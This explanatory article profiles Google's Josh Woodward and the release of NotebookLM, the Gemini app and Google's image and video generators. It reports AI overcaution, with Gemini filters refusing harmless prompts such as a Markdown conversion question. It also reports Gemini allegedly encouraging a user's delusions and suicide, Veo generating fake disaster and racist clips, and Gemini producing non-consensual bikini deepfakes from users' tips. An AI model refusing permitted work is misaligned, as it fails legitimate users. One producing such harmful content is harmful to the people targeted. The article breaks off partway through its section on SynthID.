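# Josh Woodward on releasing the Gemini app and Google Labs products

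## Woodward's career, Google Labs and the making of NotebookLM

Josh Woodward is the Google vice president who runs Google Labs, the Gemini app and AI Studio. Google Labs builds experimental AI products and releases them early to find out whether people want them. The Gemini app is Google's consumer chatbot and assistant, and AI Studio is a site where developers build software on Gemini, the same family of AI models that powers the app. Since 2023 Woodward has spoken often about releasing such products quickly, and less often about limiting the harm they might do. Several of the products have now been in use long enough for readers to compare his statements with the results.

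Woodward comes from Oklahoma and joined Google in 2009. citiesabc's *Josh Woodward*, the show notes to a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dinis Guarda, credits him with work on Chromebooks (laptops built around Google's web browser), the payment service Google Pay, and Next Billion Users, which made products for people coming online for the first time. He helped found Next Billion Users, according to Google's short biography, *Josh Woodward*. By 2022 Google listed him as a senior director of product management in Labs. In April 2025 he also took on the Gemini app.

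The present Google Labs is the second of that name. Google opened the first in 2002 to let the public try prototypes, and closed it in 2011. The company revived the name in 2021 for a division that worked mainly on virtual and augmented reality, then relaunched Labs in 2023 around generative AI. Woodward credits Clay Bavor, then a Google executive, with restarting it. Labs sits outside the large product groups such as Search and Chrome, and works closely with Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory.

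### How Labs releases a product

Woodward explained how Labs develops products in *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*, a podcast interview that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in March 2025. Management picks the broad areas, which Woodward compares to choosing a pond to fish in. One is the future of software development, since Google employs tens of thousands of developers. A team of four or five people then finds a real user problem in that area. The teams don't keep multi-quarter roadmaps. They try to get a working product to users 50 to 100 days after having the idea. The first milestone they celebrate is 10,000 weekly active users, which Woodward joked is too few to show up on dashboards elsewhere in Google.

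Two projects show the pace. *The Google VP on Gemini and NotebookLM Reveals All* (Yang, 2025) reports that the team behind Flow TV, a showcase for clips from Google's video tool Flow, shipped it in 86 days. Project Mariner, an experimental agent that operates a web browser, took 84 days.

Statistics are of little help with so few users, so Woodward tells his product managers to ignore them and instead sit with customers to see whether their eyes light up. Yang adds that he sends teams to coffee shops and university campuses to do this. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Woodward calls this stage far more art than science. He also agrees in that interview with the investor Paul Graham's advice to build things that do not quite work yet and cost too much, because the underlying models will improve. He says a product that depends on models getting smarter, cheaper and faster is in a good position,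 and he tells teams whose products do not to "question your existence". He does not mention that a product built this way reaches its first users when it is least reliable.

Labs began as an incubator, where success after the sprint meant handing a project to another part of Google. AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside software uses to call the models, went to Google DeepMind, though AI Studio has since come back under Woodward. By 2025 he was equally interested in keeping a product and turning it into a business. He also considers stopping a project a good outcome, because "if they're all working, you're not swinging big enough". He adds that a unit run like this has to treat failure as normal and rethink promotion and pay to match.

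Woodward explained the hurry most clearly in *Josh Woodward on Google's AI Revolution*, a written interview by Thomas from late 2025. In early work, he wrote, "the biggest risk is that you're making something no one wants", and the longer a team waits to find out, the worse off it is. Teams always learn something from a release, and much of it is unwelcome. They may find that people misunderstand the prototype, that a feature disappoints, or that an assumption behind the whole idea is false. Raiza Martin, who led the NotebookLM team, similarly told the podcast Latent Space that the unit's job was to try a lot of things and see what users responded to. In a separate Sequoia Capital interview, the NotebookLM team said it set itself fake deadlines to keep up momentum.

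This is hard to fault as an argument about products. Builders do misjudge what people want, and a failure in front of 10,000 people does less damage than one in front of a hundred million. But Woodward's sentence is about risk to the project. The same procedure catches risks to users, or to people who never use the product, only if those harms show up in what the team is watching. A user's face will show at once that a button is confusing, but a fluent, false answer may produce the delight the team hopes to see.

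### What Woodward says about risk in general

Woodward made most of his comments on the subject in the last few minutes of his interview with Sequoia's hosts, when they asked which topics deserve more attention and whether he held any contrarian views. He thinks people in AI talk too little about taste. If some AI output is going to be slop, he expects good design and what he called "veracity and truth" to become more valuable. He also asked founders to consider what values they were building into their companies, and whether they meant to replace people or amplify human creativity; he favored the latter. He said tools made at a moment like this can shape later generations for good or bad, and builders should "think about the consequences downstream".

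These remarks give little detail. The only concrete limits he mentioned in the interview were some blunt rules on Project Mariner, such as a ban on buying anything. He described no general test that Labs products must pass before release, and no finding that would lead him to hold one back. This is surely partly because of who interviewed him. Sequoia's hosts invest in start-ups and mostly asked about markets, and Thomas had coached Woodward in a Google leadership programme. Neither interview includes a question about misuse.

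Guarda did raise the subject in the 2026 interview. The running order lists a segment headed "AI love or AI Fearmongering?" from 11:49 to 14:17, out of about seventeen minutes. The citiesabc notes give the heading but don't summarize the answer. The word "fearmongering" is the programme's, and the notes don't attribute that view to Woodward.

His general statements show little about how he weighs harm against speed, so the products are better evidence. NotebookLM comes first here because it has the longest history of any Labs product and its central design idea is a precaution against one kind of error.

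### NotebookLM, from Project Tailwind to Gemini Notebook

NotebookLM is a research assistant that answers questions about documents the user supplies. It began in the summer of 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, when Bavor and Woodward sent a cold email to Steven Johnson, who had written about a dozen books and whose work they had both read. Johnson had been looking for decades for the perfect tool for thinking and writing, and they offered to build it with him. Google had no job category for someone like him, so Woodward worked one out with the personnel department, and Johnson joined as a visiting scholar. Woodward told Sequoia Capital that Johnson's respect for sources and citations shows in the finished product.

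In *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025), a history on Google's own blog, Johnson recalls that four or five people working part-time built the first prototype in six weeks. Google announced the tool as Project Tailwind at its I/O developer conference in May 2023 and released it that July as NotebookLM, at first to a limited group. The prototype fits the Labs timetable well, but the release was slower, with about a year between the idea and the first outside users. Google employees were testing the tool in the meantime, so the team had some of the information that Woodward says only use can give, although employees are not typical users.

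After the release, the team opened a Discord server to talk with users directly. Gartenberg traces the first new features to those conversations: saving an answer as a note, automatic suggestions for questions, and in-line citations, which link a statement to the passage behind it. The citations matter most here because they let a reader check an answer sentence by sentence. The team added them because people outside Google asked, so early release worked as Woodward says it does, at least for this fault.

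Audio Overviews, the feature that made NotebookLM famous, turns a user's documents into a spoken conversation between two synthetic hosts, in the style of a chatty American podcast. Woodward demonstrated it on stage at Google I/O in May 2024, and Google released it that September. The team had planned to add four languages to English, but researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models could handle many more. Google released support for over 80 languages in April 2025, and the number of Audio Overviews made each day doubled within two weeks. The total number of users doubled a few weeks later, after Google launched a mobile app.

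On 16 July 2026 Woodward announced a new name, in a post of his own, Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. He put its use at more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations. The product remains separate, but its notebooks also open inside the Gemini app and were due to appear in Google Search, so it has ended up somewhere between the two outcomes Woodward describes for a successful experiment. The same update gave each notebook a secure cloud computer on which it can write and run code to analyse the user's sources, starting with the most expensive subscriptions. (The older name is used below, since the research on the product's accuracy uses it.)

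All these figures are Google's, and they measure demand. The release also had consequences that user counts don't measure. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, notes that individuals began publishing the synthetic conversations alongside human podcasts to make money almost as soon as the feature came out, although Google had presented it as a private research aid. Rettberg also reports that the public radio host David Greene has sued Google, arguing that the deeper of the two voices copies his without payment or permission. Google replies that the voice has nothing to do with Greene. His complaint comes from outside the group of users whose reactions a Labs team studies.

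### How source grounding works, and where it fails

A chatbot without documents to consult answers from what its model retained from training, and when the model retained nothing reliable, it often produces something plausible instead. Source grounding means having the model answer from documents the user supplies and cite the passages it used. This is usually done through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits the documents into short passages and indexes them. When the user asks a question, the software searches the index for the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model's answer includes links to the passages so the user can check it against them.

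This should help because the model has the relevant text and less need to guess, and the reader can catch a wrong guess quickly. The design also has limits. If the search misses a relevant passage, the model doesn't receive it, and if the document is wrong, a faithful answer will be wrong too. The model also keeps its general knowledge, which it needs to understand the passages. As Rettberg explains, NotebookLM's answers combine that knowledge with the passages, and a reader cannot always tell from the wording which part came from where.

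Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, measured how much grounding helps on the kind of task journalists do. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five questions, ranging from a very broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about testimony in particular court cases. In the summer of 2025, they put the questions to NotebookLM, ChatGPT and the Gemini app with 10, 100 or all 300 documents loaded, though ChatGPT accepted only 100. One author then checked each sentence of the answers for statements that the documents did not support.

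NotebookLM had at least one such statement in 2 of its 15 answers, or 13%, compared with 40% each for ChatGPT and the Gemini app. Google makes both NotebookLM and the Gemini app, and both run on Gemini models, but the app took in all the documents at once, around 923,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), whereas NotebookLM retrieved passages and cited them. Hagar and colleagues compared complete products, so they could not isolate the cause of the difference, though they lean toward crediting grounding with citations. The sample was also so small that one more faulty answer would have taken NotebookLM from 13% to 20%, and they call the findings directional.

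I would give more weight to their finding about the kind of error if the report's evidence for it didn't come from the same small set of answers.

The models seldom invented names or figures, but they did over-interpret their sources. An answer would describe an article as written for a general audience when nothing in the article indicated this, or present a senator's opinion about TikTok at a hearing as fact. All three tools did this. Citations are a weak defence against such errors because they lead to a real passage on the right subject, and the reader has to notice that the passage contains someone's opinion and that the answer has omitted the attribution.

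Grounding can also leave a user without an answer. In *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education* (2026), NotebookLM without notes answered 81 of 121 questions correctly (66.9%), and it gave no answer to 22 questions in at least one of three trials. Excluding those 22 questions, its accuracy was 77.8%. Supplying notes reduced the omissions. ChatGPT-4o Mini, now an old model, had the highest overall accuracy. Missing answers are a nuisance for a student revising for an exam, though they are easier to notice than wrong ones.

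Audio Overviews weaken the protection further. Listeners cannot open a citation mid-sentence, and the format calls for background, enthusiasm and banter that the documents may not contain. Rettberg tested this by uploading material far removed from the hosts' American manner. NotebookLM turned the Norwegian papers of a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen into a discussion that overlooked publicly funded education and brought in the tuition-dependent budget model of American universities. A Norwegian joke lost its pun. Rettberg also generated 20 conversations from a PDF of one blank white page. The hosts treated the page as a puzzle, a conspiracy or a work of art, and in one case a host recalled walking past a friend while staring at a phone. Tests with a few deliberately awkward documents don't show how often ordinary users meet such problems, but the blank page shows that the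 feature could produce conversations without any source material.

*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) describes a subtler case. The researchers gave NotebookLM "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and the conversation it generated mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. That is true, but it could not have come from the paper, because ChatGPT did not exist yet. The researchers therefore distinguish factual correctness, which is whether a claim is true, from faithfulness, which is whether the claim is in the source. A listener would probably enjoy the remark about ChatGPT and learn from it, but could not tell it from a claim in the paper, and another such addition might be false.

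Dutta and colleagues tested five models, not NotebookLM itself. They had the models write podcast scripts from about 1,500 documents, and used a language model to rate each turn of the conversation from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 5 (faithful). The best of the five, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 3.89. Scripts based on academic papers scored lowest of the five document types, perhaps because the models' training data covers the subjects well and they add material from it unasked.

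They also tried to fix unfaithful turns with a small second model that checks each turn against the source as soon as the first model writes it. If a turn looks unfaithful, the first model rewrites it using only facts in the document before the conversation continues. On 40 documents set aside for testing, this raised GPT-4o's average from 4.2 to 4.4 for familiar types of document and from 4.0 to 4.4 for unfamiliar ones. The checking model was noticeably worse at recognising unfaithful turns than faithful ones, because the additions it misses are usually plausible.

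## Running the Gemini app: priorities, complaints and fixes

On 2 April 2025 Google told staff in its AI division that Woodward, who had helped start NotebookLM, would take over the Gemini app from Sissie Hsiao. Hsiao had led the chatbot since it was called Bard and would step down immediately. In internal memos quoted in Albergotti's *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, wrote that the move would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app". Hsiao called her time "chapter 1" and said she was optimistic about handing over to Woodward for "chapter 2". All three declined to comment, but a company spokesperson confirmed the change in Reuters' *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down* (2025) and said Woodward would continue to lead Google Labs.

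Google's models were doing better than its chatbot at the time. Gemini 2.5 had topped several benchmarks the week before, yet the Gemini chatbot drew only about a tenth of ChatGPT's web traffic, according to the Similarweb figures in McKay's *Josh Woodward, Head of Google Labs, Takes Charge of Gemini App*. The app also had a history of public mistakes. Critics had attacked Bard at its launch for inventing facts, and the image generator had later put women and people of colour into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope. The journalist Albergotti thought the company should now throw "a lot more spaghetti against the wall" and build more products like NotebookLM, advice that fairly describes what Labs already did.

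Woodward told Thomas that he set aside time in his first week to learn from the team, partners, people who loved the app and people who had stopped using it. Asking former users was sensible because they don't usually send feedback.

On 1 May 2025 Woodward set out his plans in a post, which 9to5Google's *Google wants Gemini to be your 'personal, proactive, and powerful' assistant* describes. "Personal" meant that Gemini would draw on a user's past chats, and later on Gmail, Photos, Calendar, Search and YouTube. The team called this "pcontext" and was already testing it on its own members' data. "Proactive" meant offering suggestions before the user asked, and "powerful" meant using the newest models to turn ideas into action. He also wanted everyone, especially students, to be able to try all this for free.

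The three priorities all describe what the assistant should be able to do, and reliability isn't among them. The first two make reliability matter more, because an assistant that reads someone's email and offers unprompted advice can go wrong in more ways than one that waits for a question. The team took the precaution of testing on its own data, though employees were again standing in for ordinary users.

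The app was already growing fast when Woodward took over. Its monthly users almost quadrupled in the five months before his appointment, from 90 million in October 2024 to 350 million in March 2025, according to court documents cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). Google (2025) reported 400 million in May 2025, and Google (2025) reported more than 650 million that October. The count passed 750 million early in 2026, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*, and reached 950 million by July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

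The Gemini app reached a billion monthly active users in August, SiliconANGLE reported on the 11th in *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called Gemini the company's fastest-growing product ever, according to Kanchwala's *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, repeated the user figure with its October results, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) puts the gain over twelve months at 350 million.

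It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to Woodward. New models arrived during the same period, and Google credited its Nano Banana image generator alone with 23 million new users by September 2025. A monthly count also includes anyone who opened the app once and disliked it. But the app's size matters for safety, because a fault that hits one monthly user in ten thousand now affects 100,000 people, ten times the audience a Labs team celebrates as its first milestone.

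### How a complaint becomes a fix

Woodward handles many of the app's fixes in public. Users complain on X or Reddit, he or a colleague replies, the team changes something, and he announces the change on X. He calls the small faults that can be fixed this way "papercuts". The process applies Labs' habit of learning from early users to a product that people already depend on.

The change to usage limits in May 2026 shows the whole sequence. Few users had needed to think about limits before then. From 17 May, according to Google's notice to users, the app measured how much computing each request needed, so a short question used little of a user's allowance and a video or a long coding task used much more. The allowance refilled every five hours until the user reached a weekly limit. By 21 May, 9to5Google had reported complaints in *Gemini's new usage limits are live, and users already seem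 frustrated* (2026).

One complaint came from Ashutosh Shrivastava, an AI Pro subscriber, who posted a video as evidence. Shrivastava had a full five-hour allowance and asked Gemini to make one video. Gemini worked for three or four minutes, used up the entire allowance and then failed to produce it. Woodward replied, "Yikes, let us take a look!", as reported in Android Authority's *Gemini user hits 5-hour usage cap after a single prompt, Google responds*.

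Woodward announced several fixes on 29 May, twelve days after the limits took effect, which Li (2026) lists in *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints*. Google capped the share of an allowance that one request to its Gemini 3.1 Pro model could use, which helped people who attached large files. Requests to its lightest model, Flash-Lite, stopped counting towards the allowance. Google also fixed a bug that had caused one or two videos from its Omni model to use up some people's allowances, and doubled the number of Omni videos allowed on its most expensive plan. Failed requests would not count either, because "our system mistakes are on us, not you", Woodward wrote in a thread quoted by Thurrott (2026).

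These changes seem to answer Shrivastava's complaint in full, and twelve days is quick for a company of Google's size. But the underlying system stayed. Android Authority had reported that many users could not tell in advance how much of their allowance a task would use, and for this Woodward could only promise more detailed breakdowns and notifications. Google could presumably have found out before the launch that a single video might use up an allowance, rather than leaving paying customers to discover it. Still, the harm was small and reversible, and learning from users makes most sense in such cases.

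The loss of users' chats in February 2026 was more serious. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected the complaints, which first appeared on Reddit. One person lost about a year of conversations from the app's sidebar. Another was in the middle of a chat when everything vanished, including research, code and months of other work. Paying subscribers lost chats too.

*Incident affecting Gemini* (2026), an entry in Google's public log of faults, dates the start of the incident to 16:30 UTC on 18 February. An internal job had deleted valid metadata that the app uses to list conversations. The conversations survived, but the app could no longer show them in the sidebar. By the next morning, engineers had found and stopped the job. They then restored the missing metadata from backups, and the incident ended on the evening of 22 February.

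Google apologised in the log and pointed users to a separate activity page, where they could still see their old prompts. PiunikaWeb noted that this was a poor substitute because the page showed one request at a time, not the whole conversation. The replies came from Google's support channels and engineers; neither account quotes Woodward. PiunikaWeb also found near-identical reports from August, September and November 2025. Those may have had other causes, but that distinction won't matter much to users who repeatedly lose their work. Google repaired the damage from backups in February. To prevent another loss, it would have to change how internal jobs get permission to delete data, and users can't see whether it has done so.

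Some improvements have no recorded complaint that prompted them. In October 2025 Google let users switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to the more capable 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini Can Now Create Presentations Among Other Features*, BGR welcomed the change because users no longer had to start over. Li reports in *Gemini redesign moves model switcher into the prompt bar* that it arrived with a redesign that put the model menu next to the box where users type. Neither article mentions a request from users or a reply from Woodward, so we can't calculate a repair time. The work was also incomplete, since nine months later users were asking to move between the ordinary models and Deep Research, a mode that writes long reports, without leaving a chat.

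On 8 July 2026, Woodward asked people on X to name things they were surprised Gemini still did badly and that Google "should have fixed a long time ago". He received more than 1,400 replies in twelve hours. The next day he published the ten most common requests with an answer to each, and 9to5Google's *Google asks for Gemini app feedback & details top 10 requests* reproduces both.

The top request was for Gemini to work more reliably with Google's own office software, such as Gmail and Docs. Woodward agreed that this "needs to be much better across the entire app". The second was for better tool calling, the model's use of other software to complete a request, and he promised "noticeable gains soon". He said the team would fix scrolling bugs in the phone app, let users edit any earlier message and rethink how people organise their chats. Responding to the Deep Research request, he admitted,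 "I wasn't aware of these pain points." Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reasonably took that admission as the point of asking users for complaints.

Woodward turned down only one of the ten, a request for looser rules on making images of celebrities. He wrote that Google planned to keep those rules "as-is right now". He was more open to removing the visible watermark from generated images, subject to laws that differ between countries.

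The exchange took about a day, which is a fast response, but it is too early to judge the fixes. The top two items are also much bigger problems than papercuts. Making a model call other software reliably may require a better model, and 9to5Google interpreted Woodward's answer on tool calling as a reference to future models. His ranking is also based on complaints from people who follow Google's executives on X and are willing to complain to them. They are likely to be heavy users, with an interest in connectors and Deep Research that most of the billion users don't share.

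Woodward shares the job of responding to complaints with others at Google. When users complained that the app was cluttered, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind replied that the company was making a "huge investment" in fixing it, according to Gizbot's *Google Admits Gemini Needs Work*. Google released a large redesign of the app in May 2026.

### Complaints that a quick fix does not settle

Users also complain about what Gemini refuses to do. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects reports that an app update around 26 August 2026 made the safety filters much stricter. Writers said Gemini stopped partway through stories that mentioned blood or injury, and sometimes offered a crisis helpline. One user asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, and Gemini blocked the question as a security risk. The app's rating in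 Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models".

This is weak evidence for a change in the filters. The site is anonymous and exists to document the downsides of AI, and its material comes mainly from forum posts and reviews by annoyed users. These show that many people were unhappy, but not how often Gemini refuses harmless requests or whether the cause was a new filter, a new model or something else in the update. One of the site's main pieces of evidence is a series of 26 tests in which a user found that Gemini blocked innocent character descriptions but allowed explicit drawings. The article dates that report to both 9 August and 9 September, and the later date is a day after the article's own date.

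The problem it describes is still real, and common with filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Google could please the writers by loosening the filter, but more harmful requests would get through. To reduce both kinds of error, Google needs a filter that can tell a violent scene in a novel from a threat, which requires new training and testing.

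Complaints also come mostly from people the filters blocked, such as the novelist whose chapter Gemini refused, because people the filters protected will probably never know it. If Woodward simply worked through the most common requests, the limits would tend to get looser. His answer on celebrity images suggests that he doesn't treat a request's popularity as decisive, at least when the people at risk are famous and the misuse is well known.

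In September 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated Gemini's versions for under-13s and for teenagers "high risk". It said that both appeared to be the adult product with some protections added, and that they could still give young users unsafe material, including bad advice on mental health. Google replied that it had specific safeguards for under-18s, but conceded that some responses had not worked as intended and said it had added protections.

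In a wrongful-death suit filed in 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas claims that Gemini fed his son's delusions over many conversations and encouraged his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times, but acknowledged that AI models are not perfect. Both statements came from the company rather than from Woodward.

If the father's account is right, there may have been no single reply that a user would have reported as a fault, and the person best placed to notice the problem was the one becoming unwell. Google would have to look for such conversations itself or test for them before release, because asking users what is broken won't find them.

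### Who sets the limits

A refusal in the Gemini app can have several causes. Training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Separate filters can block the user's prompt or the model's answer. The team running a particular product can add its own rules, such as stricter ones for children. The user may see much the same apology in each case.

Woodward's product teams evidently control some of this, or at least have a strong say in it. He answered for the celebrity rules in July and spoke of adjusting watermarks. AI Studio, which he also runs, lets developers change safety settings that the consumer app lacks, according to The AI Downside. But the same article cites a thread on Google's AI Studio forum where developers reported that the site sometimes erased answers midway even with the setting at "Block none". If they are right, AI Studio also has limits that its settings don't control.

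The models come from Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis announced a change in its management on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis became chair, with fewer management duties, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu had already overseen Gemini model development for more than a year, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report that draws on interviews with seven people who knew about the work. Gemini's two original technical leads left to found a company.

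Cai describes strong pressure to move faster. In April, after Anthropic previewed a more powerful model, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind needed to speed up. Google had also delayed its next flagship model by two months because it lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. The delay is evidence that Google will hold a model back for poor performance, but we can infer little from it about whether the company would do so for safety.

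At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind and join Google's corporate structure. The AI responsibility team appears to have been among them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google was moving the 90-person team from DeepMind into global affairs, which handles legal and policy matters. Critics feared the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

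Access is a concern because people who assess a model's risks need to see it early, while its builders can still change it, and this is simpler when they work in the same organisation. Working outside DeepMind could strengthen or weaken the team's independence. Staff there don't answer to the managers who are racing to finish the model, so they may find it easier to object. But a department that defends the company before governments and courts has its own reasons to prefer some findings to others. Much depends on whether the team can still delay a release.

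Woodward's position after the reorganisation is less clear. In July his X profile listed him as a vice president for Google Labs, the Gemini app and AI Studio, and the changes that Cai described were to the management of DeepMind and its models. Hassabis had announced Woodward's appointment to the Gemini app in 2025, so Kavukcuoglu's promotion may have given Woodward a new superior for that part of his job. Either way, he relies on Kavukcuoglu's teams for the models. He can have a scrolling bug fixed or a quota changed within days, but those teams have to fix any bad answer or needless refusal that comes from the model's training.

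## Image and video generators: realism, misuse and watermarks

Woodward's image and video products depend even more on new models from Google DeepMind than the chatbot does. Nano Banana is Google's model for making and editing images. A user uploads a photograph, asks for a change in ordinary words, and gets back a picture in which everything else should look the same. Veo generates short video clips with sound. Labs built Flow, a filmmaking tool, on Veo, and Google Labs' *The home for AI experiments at Google* advertises "clips, scenes and stories with consistency", meaning that a character should look the same from one clip to the next.

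Google released Veo 3 in May 2025 and the first Nano Banana that August. By September, Google credited the image model with the 23 million new users mentioned earlier. Nano Banana Pro followed in November. In the summer of 2026 Google worked on speed, and Business Today's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026) covers a version that makes a picture in about four seconds. Nano Banana 2.1 came out in October, and Google added it to Search's AI Mode, Flow and AI Studio, according to 石井 (2026) in *Google画像生成AIモデル「Nano Banana 2.1」発表*. Google Pics, an image editor, began switching to it on 16 November. Gangwar (2026) reports cleaner lettering and fewer unrequested edits in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*.

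In May 2026 Flow gained a newer video model, Gemini Omni Flash. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) also lists a free version in YouTube Shorts, where people can insert themselves into other users' eligible clips. It lists custom avatars that look and sound like the user as well. On 27 August Google (2026) announced an update that let Flow users set the first and last frames of a clip and export it in 4K. According to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), the latest version, from 5 November, makes 15-second clips and costs 30% less.

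### What Woodward wanted from generated video

When Sequoia Capital's hosts asked Woodward in March 2025 which kind of AI application would break out that year, he answered "Video". He said Veo 2, the model at the time, needed hundreds of computers to run. He called an eight-second clip "obscenely expensive", but Labs was building for a time when people would generate five at once without thinking about the cost. Twenty months later Google was selling clips almost twice as long and cutting the price, so the bet seems to be paying off.

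Woodward judged quality partly by what AI filmmakers call the cherry-pick rate, the number of times they have to run a model to get a clip worth keeping. He thought the rate was falling towards one with Veo 2. He recalled the failures of earlier models, such as the clips of Will Smith eating pasta and the hands with six fingers, and said the physics was now "close enough".

A better video model removes faults that bother filmmakers, such as a sixth finger, but those faults also help people who come across a clip recognize that it is fake. Woodward didn't make this connection in the interview, though his remarks on "veracity and truth" came close.

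Woodward said the video tools were meant to let people without money or training make films and to help professionals make better ones. He expected viewers to steer and remix what they watched, and mentioned avatars, lip reanimation and voice cloning as technologies that might be combined in new products. Omni's avatars and the remixing of Shorts are close to that prediction. He did not discuss there whose faces and voices people would use.

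Labs was also looking for a visiting filmmaker, a role modelled on Steven Johnson's work on NotebookLM. A filmmaker will notice when a sweater changes colour between scenes, but has less reason to think about a stranger whose face appears in someone else's clip.

Woodward's October 2025 interview with Yang opened with a nearly six-minute live demonstration of Nano Banana's most popular uses. Yang lists eight topics for the conversation, and none is misuse or truthfulness. Woodward made his clearest public statement on the safety of generated media ten months later, when he announced that users could switch off the visible watermark.

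### False scenes

Journalists tested Veo 3 soon after its release. In *Google's Veo 3 AI video generator is a slop monger's dream*, a reporter asked for a video of Seattle's Space Needle on fire and got one without needing a cleverly worded prompt. The model also turned the reporter's own photograph of Mount Rainier into a video of an eruption with smoke and lava. The reporter could see how someone might cause trouble by adding a clip of a news anchor. But Veo refused when the reporter uploaded pictures of themselves and asked for a video with specific dialogue.

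The safeguards in this test therefore stopped a user from fabricating a real person's speech, but not from faking a disaster at a real place. One reporter's handful of requests is too small a sample to show how often Veo refused such prompts. The test does show that a user with no special skill could make convincing disaster footage, which is roughly what Woodward meant by lowering the bar.

Fake videos soon spread on social media. In October 2025 a user on X shared a video of British protesters forming an illuminated "No Kings" banner against Donald Trump, which drew more than 154,000 views within two days. PolitiFact's *No Kings AI video UK protest* identified it as fake partly from the Veo watermark in the bottom right corner. AAP's *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* also cited a Veo watermark as evidence that a video of supposed Israeli protesters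 apologising to Iran was fake.

Many viewers missed the watermark or ignored it. 404 Media's *Real Footage Combined With a AI Slop About DC* describes a Veo video with 146,000 views about police clearing a homeless camp in Washington. The reporter had to scroll past many comments thanking the president and the police to find anyone who said it was fake. The voiceover was roughly accurate about events in the city, which probably made the invented pictures easier to believe.

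The watchdog Media Matters found numerous eight-second clips on TikTok with the Veo mark that used racist and antisemitic stereotypes, and one had more than 14 million views, according to Particle.news's *Racist AI Clips From Google’s Veo 3 Go Viral on TikTok Unchecked*. Media Matters collected videos that people had already published, so its finding doesn't show how many similar requests Veo blocked. It does show that Google's safeguards let some through, and that a label does little against this kind of harm, because a racist video insults the same people whether or not viewers know that AI made it.

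Before Woodward ran the Gemini app, Google had learned that bias in generated pictures is hard to correct. When Google explained why Gemini had inaccurately put people of colour into historical scenes, it said it had tuned the model to show a range of people. This tuning makes sense for a request such as "someone walking a dog", because a model trained on unbalanced data may otherwise keep drawing the same kind of person. But it didn't allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The problem is hard to fix quickly, since a general instruction to vary people's appearance can improve the result for one request and make the next one inaccurate.

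### Altered photographs of real people

The most serious reports concern photographs of women. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a Reddit thread in which users traded tips for getting Gemini to make pictures of women in revealing clothes. Many of the pictures showed women who didn't exist. But one user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for someone to put her in a bikini, and another user supplied the image. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED pointed them out.

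In *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, a summary of a December 2025 WIRED report, Mwende (2025) says that users often made and shared bikini deepfakes of women without their consent. According to Legal Service India, WIRED also tested the tools and found that simple requests to Gemini and ChatGPT turned photographs of fully clothed women into realistic bikini pictures. In the same article, Google, rather than Woodward personally, replied that it bans sexually explicit content and keeps improving its systems.

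The reply doesn't quite address the complaint. A picture of a woman in a bikini is not sexually explicit by most definitions, so a filter that checked only the finished image might not flag it. The harm comes from altering her photograph without her consent. Google would have to compare the uploaded photograph with the result to detect the change, and even that comparison wouldn't show whether she had consented.

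Digital Camera World had found a related gap in Gemini's photo editing. The app refused to generate deepfakes of real people until the reporter gave it a photo. The magazine quotes Google as saying that "Gemini may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", and that it encourages feedback and offers tools for reporting content. Woodward also uses feedback to fix papercuts, but it works much less well here because the person who asked for the picture got what they wanted and has no reason to complain. The woman in it may never have used Gemini, and may not find out about the image until other people have seen it.

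### How SynthID works

Google's main technical defense against deception is SynthID, an invisible watermark introduced in 2023. For images, Google trains two neural networks together. The first adds a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people can't see, and the second learns to detect it. During training, software crops, compresses or otherwise alters the marked images, and adjusts both networks so that the mark stays detectable without spoiling the picture. The pattern runs through the image, so cutting off a corner doesn't remove it the way it would remove a logo in that corner.

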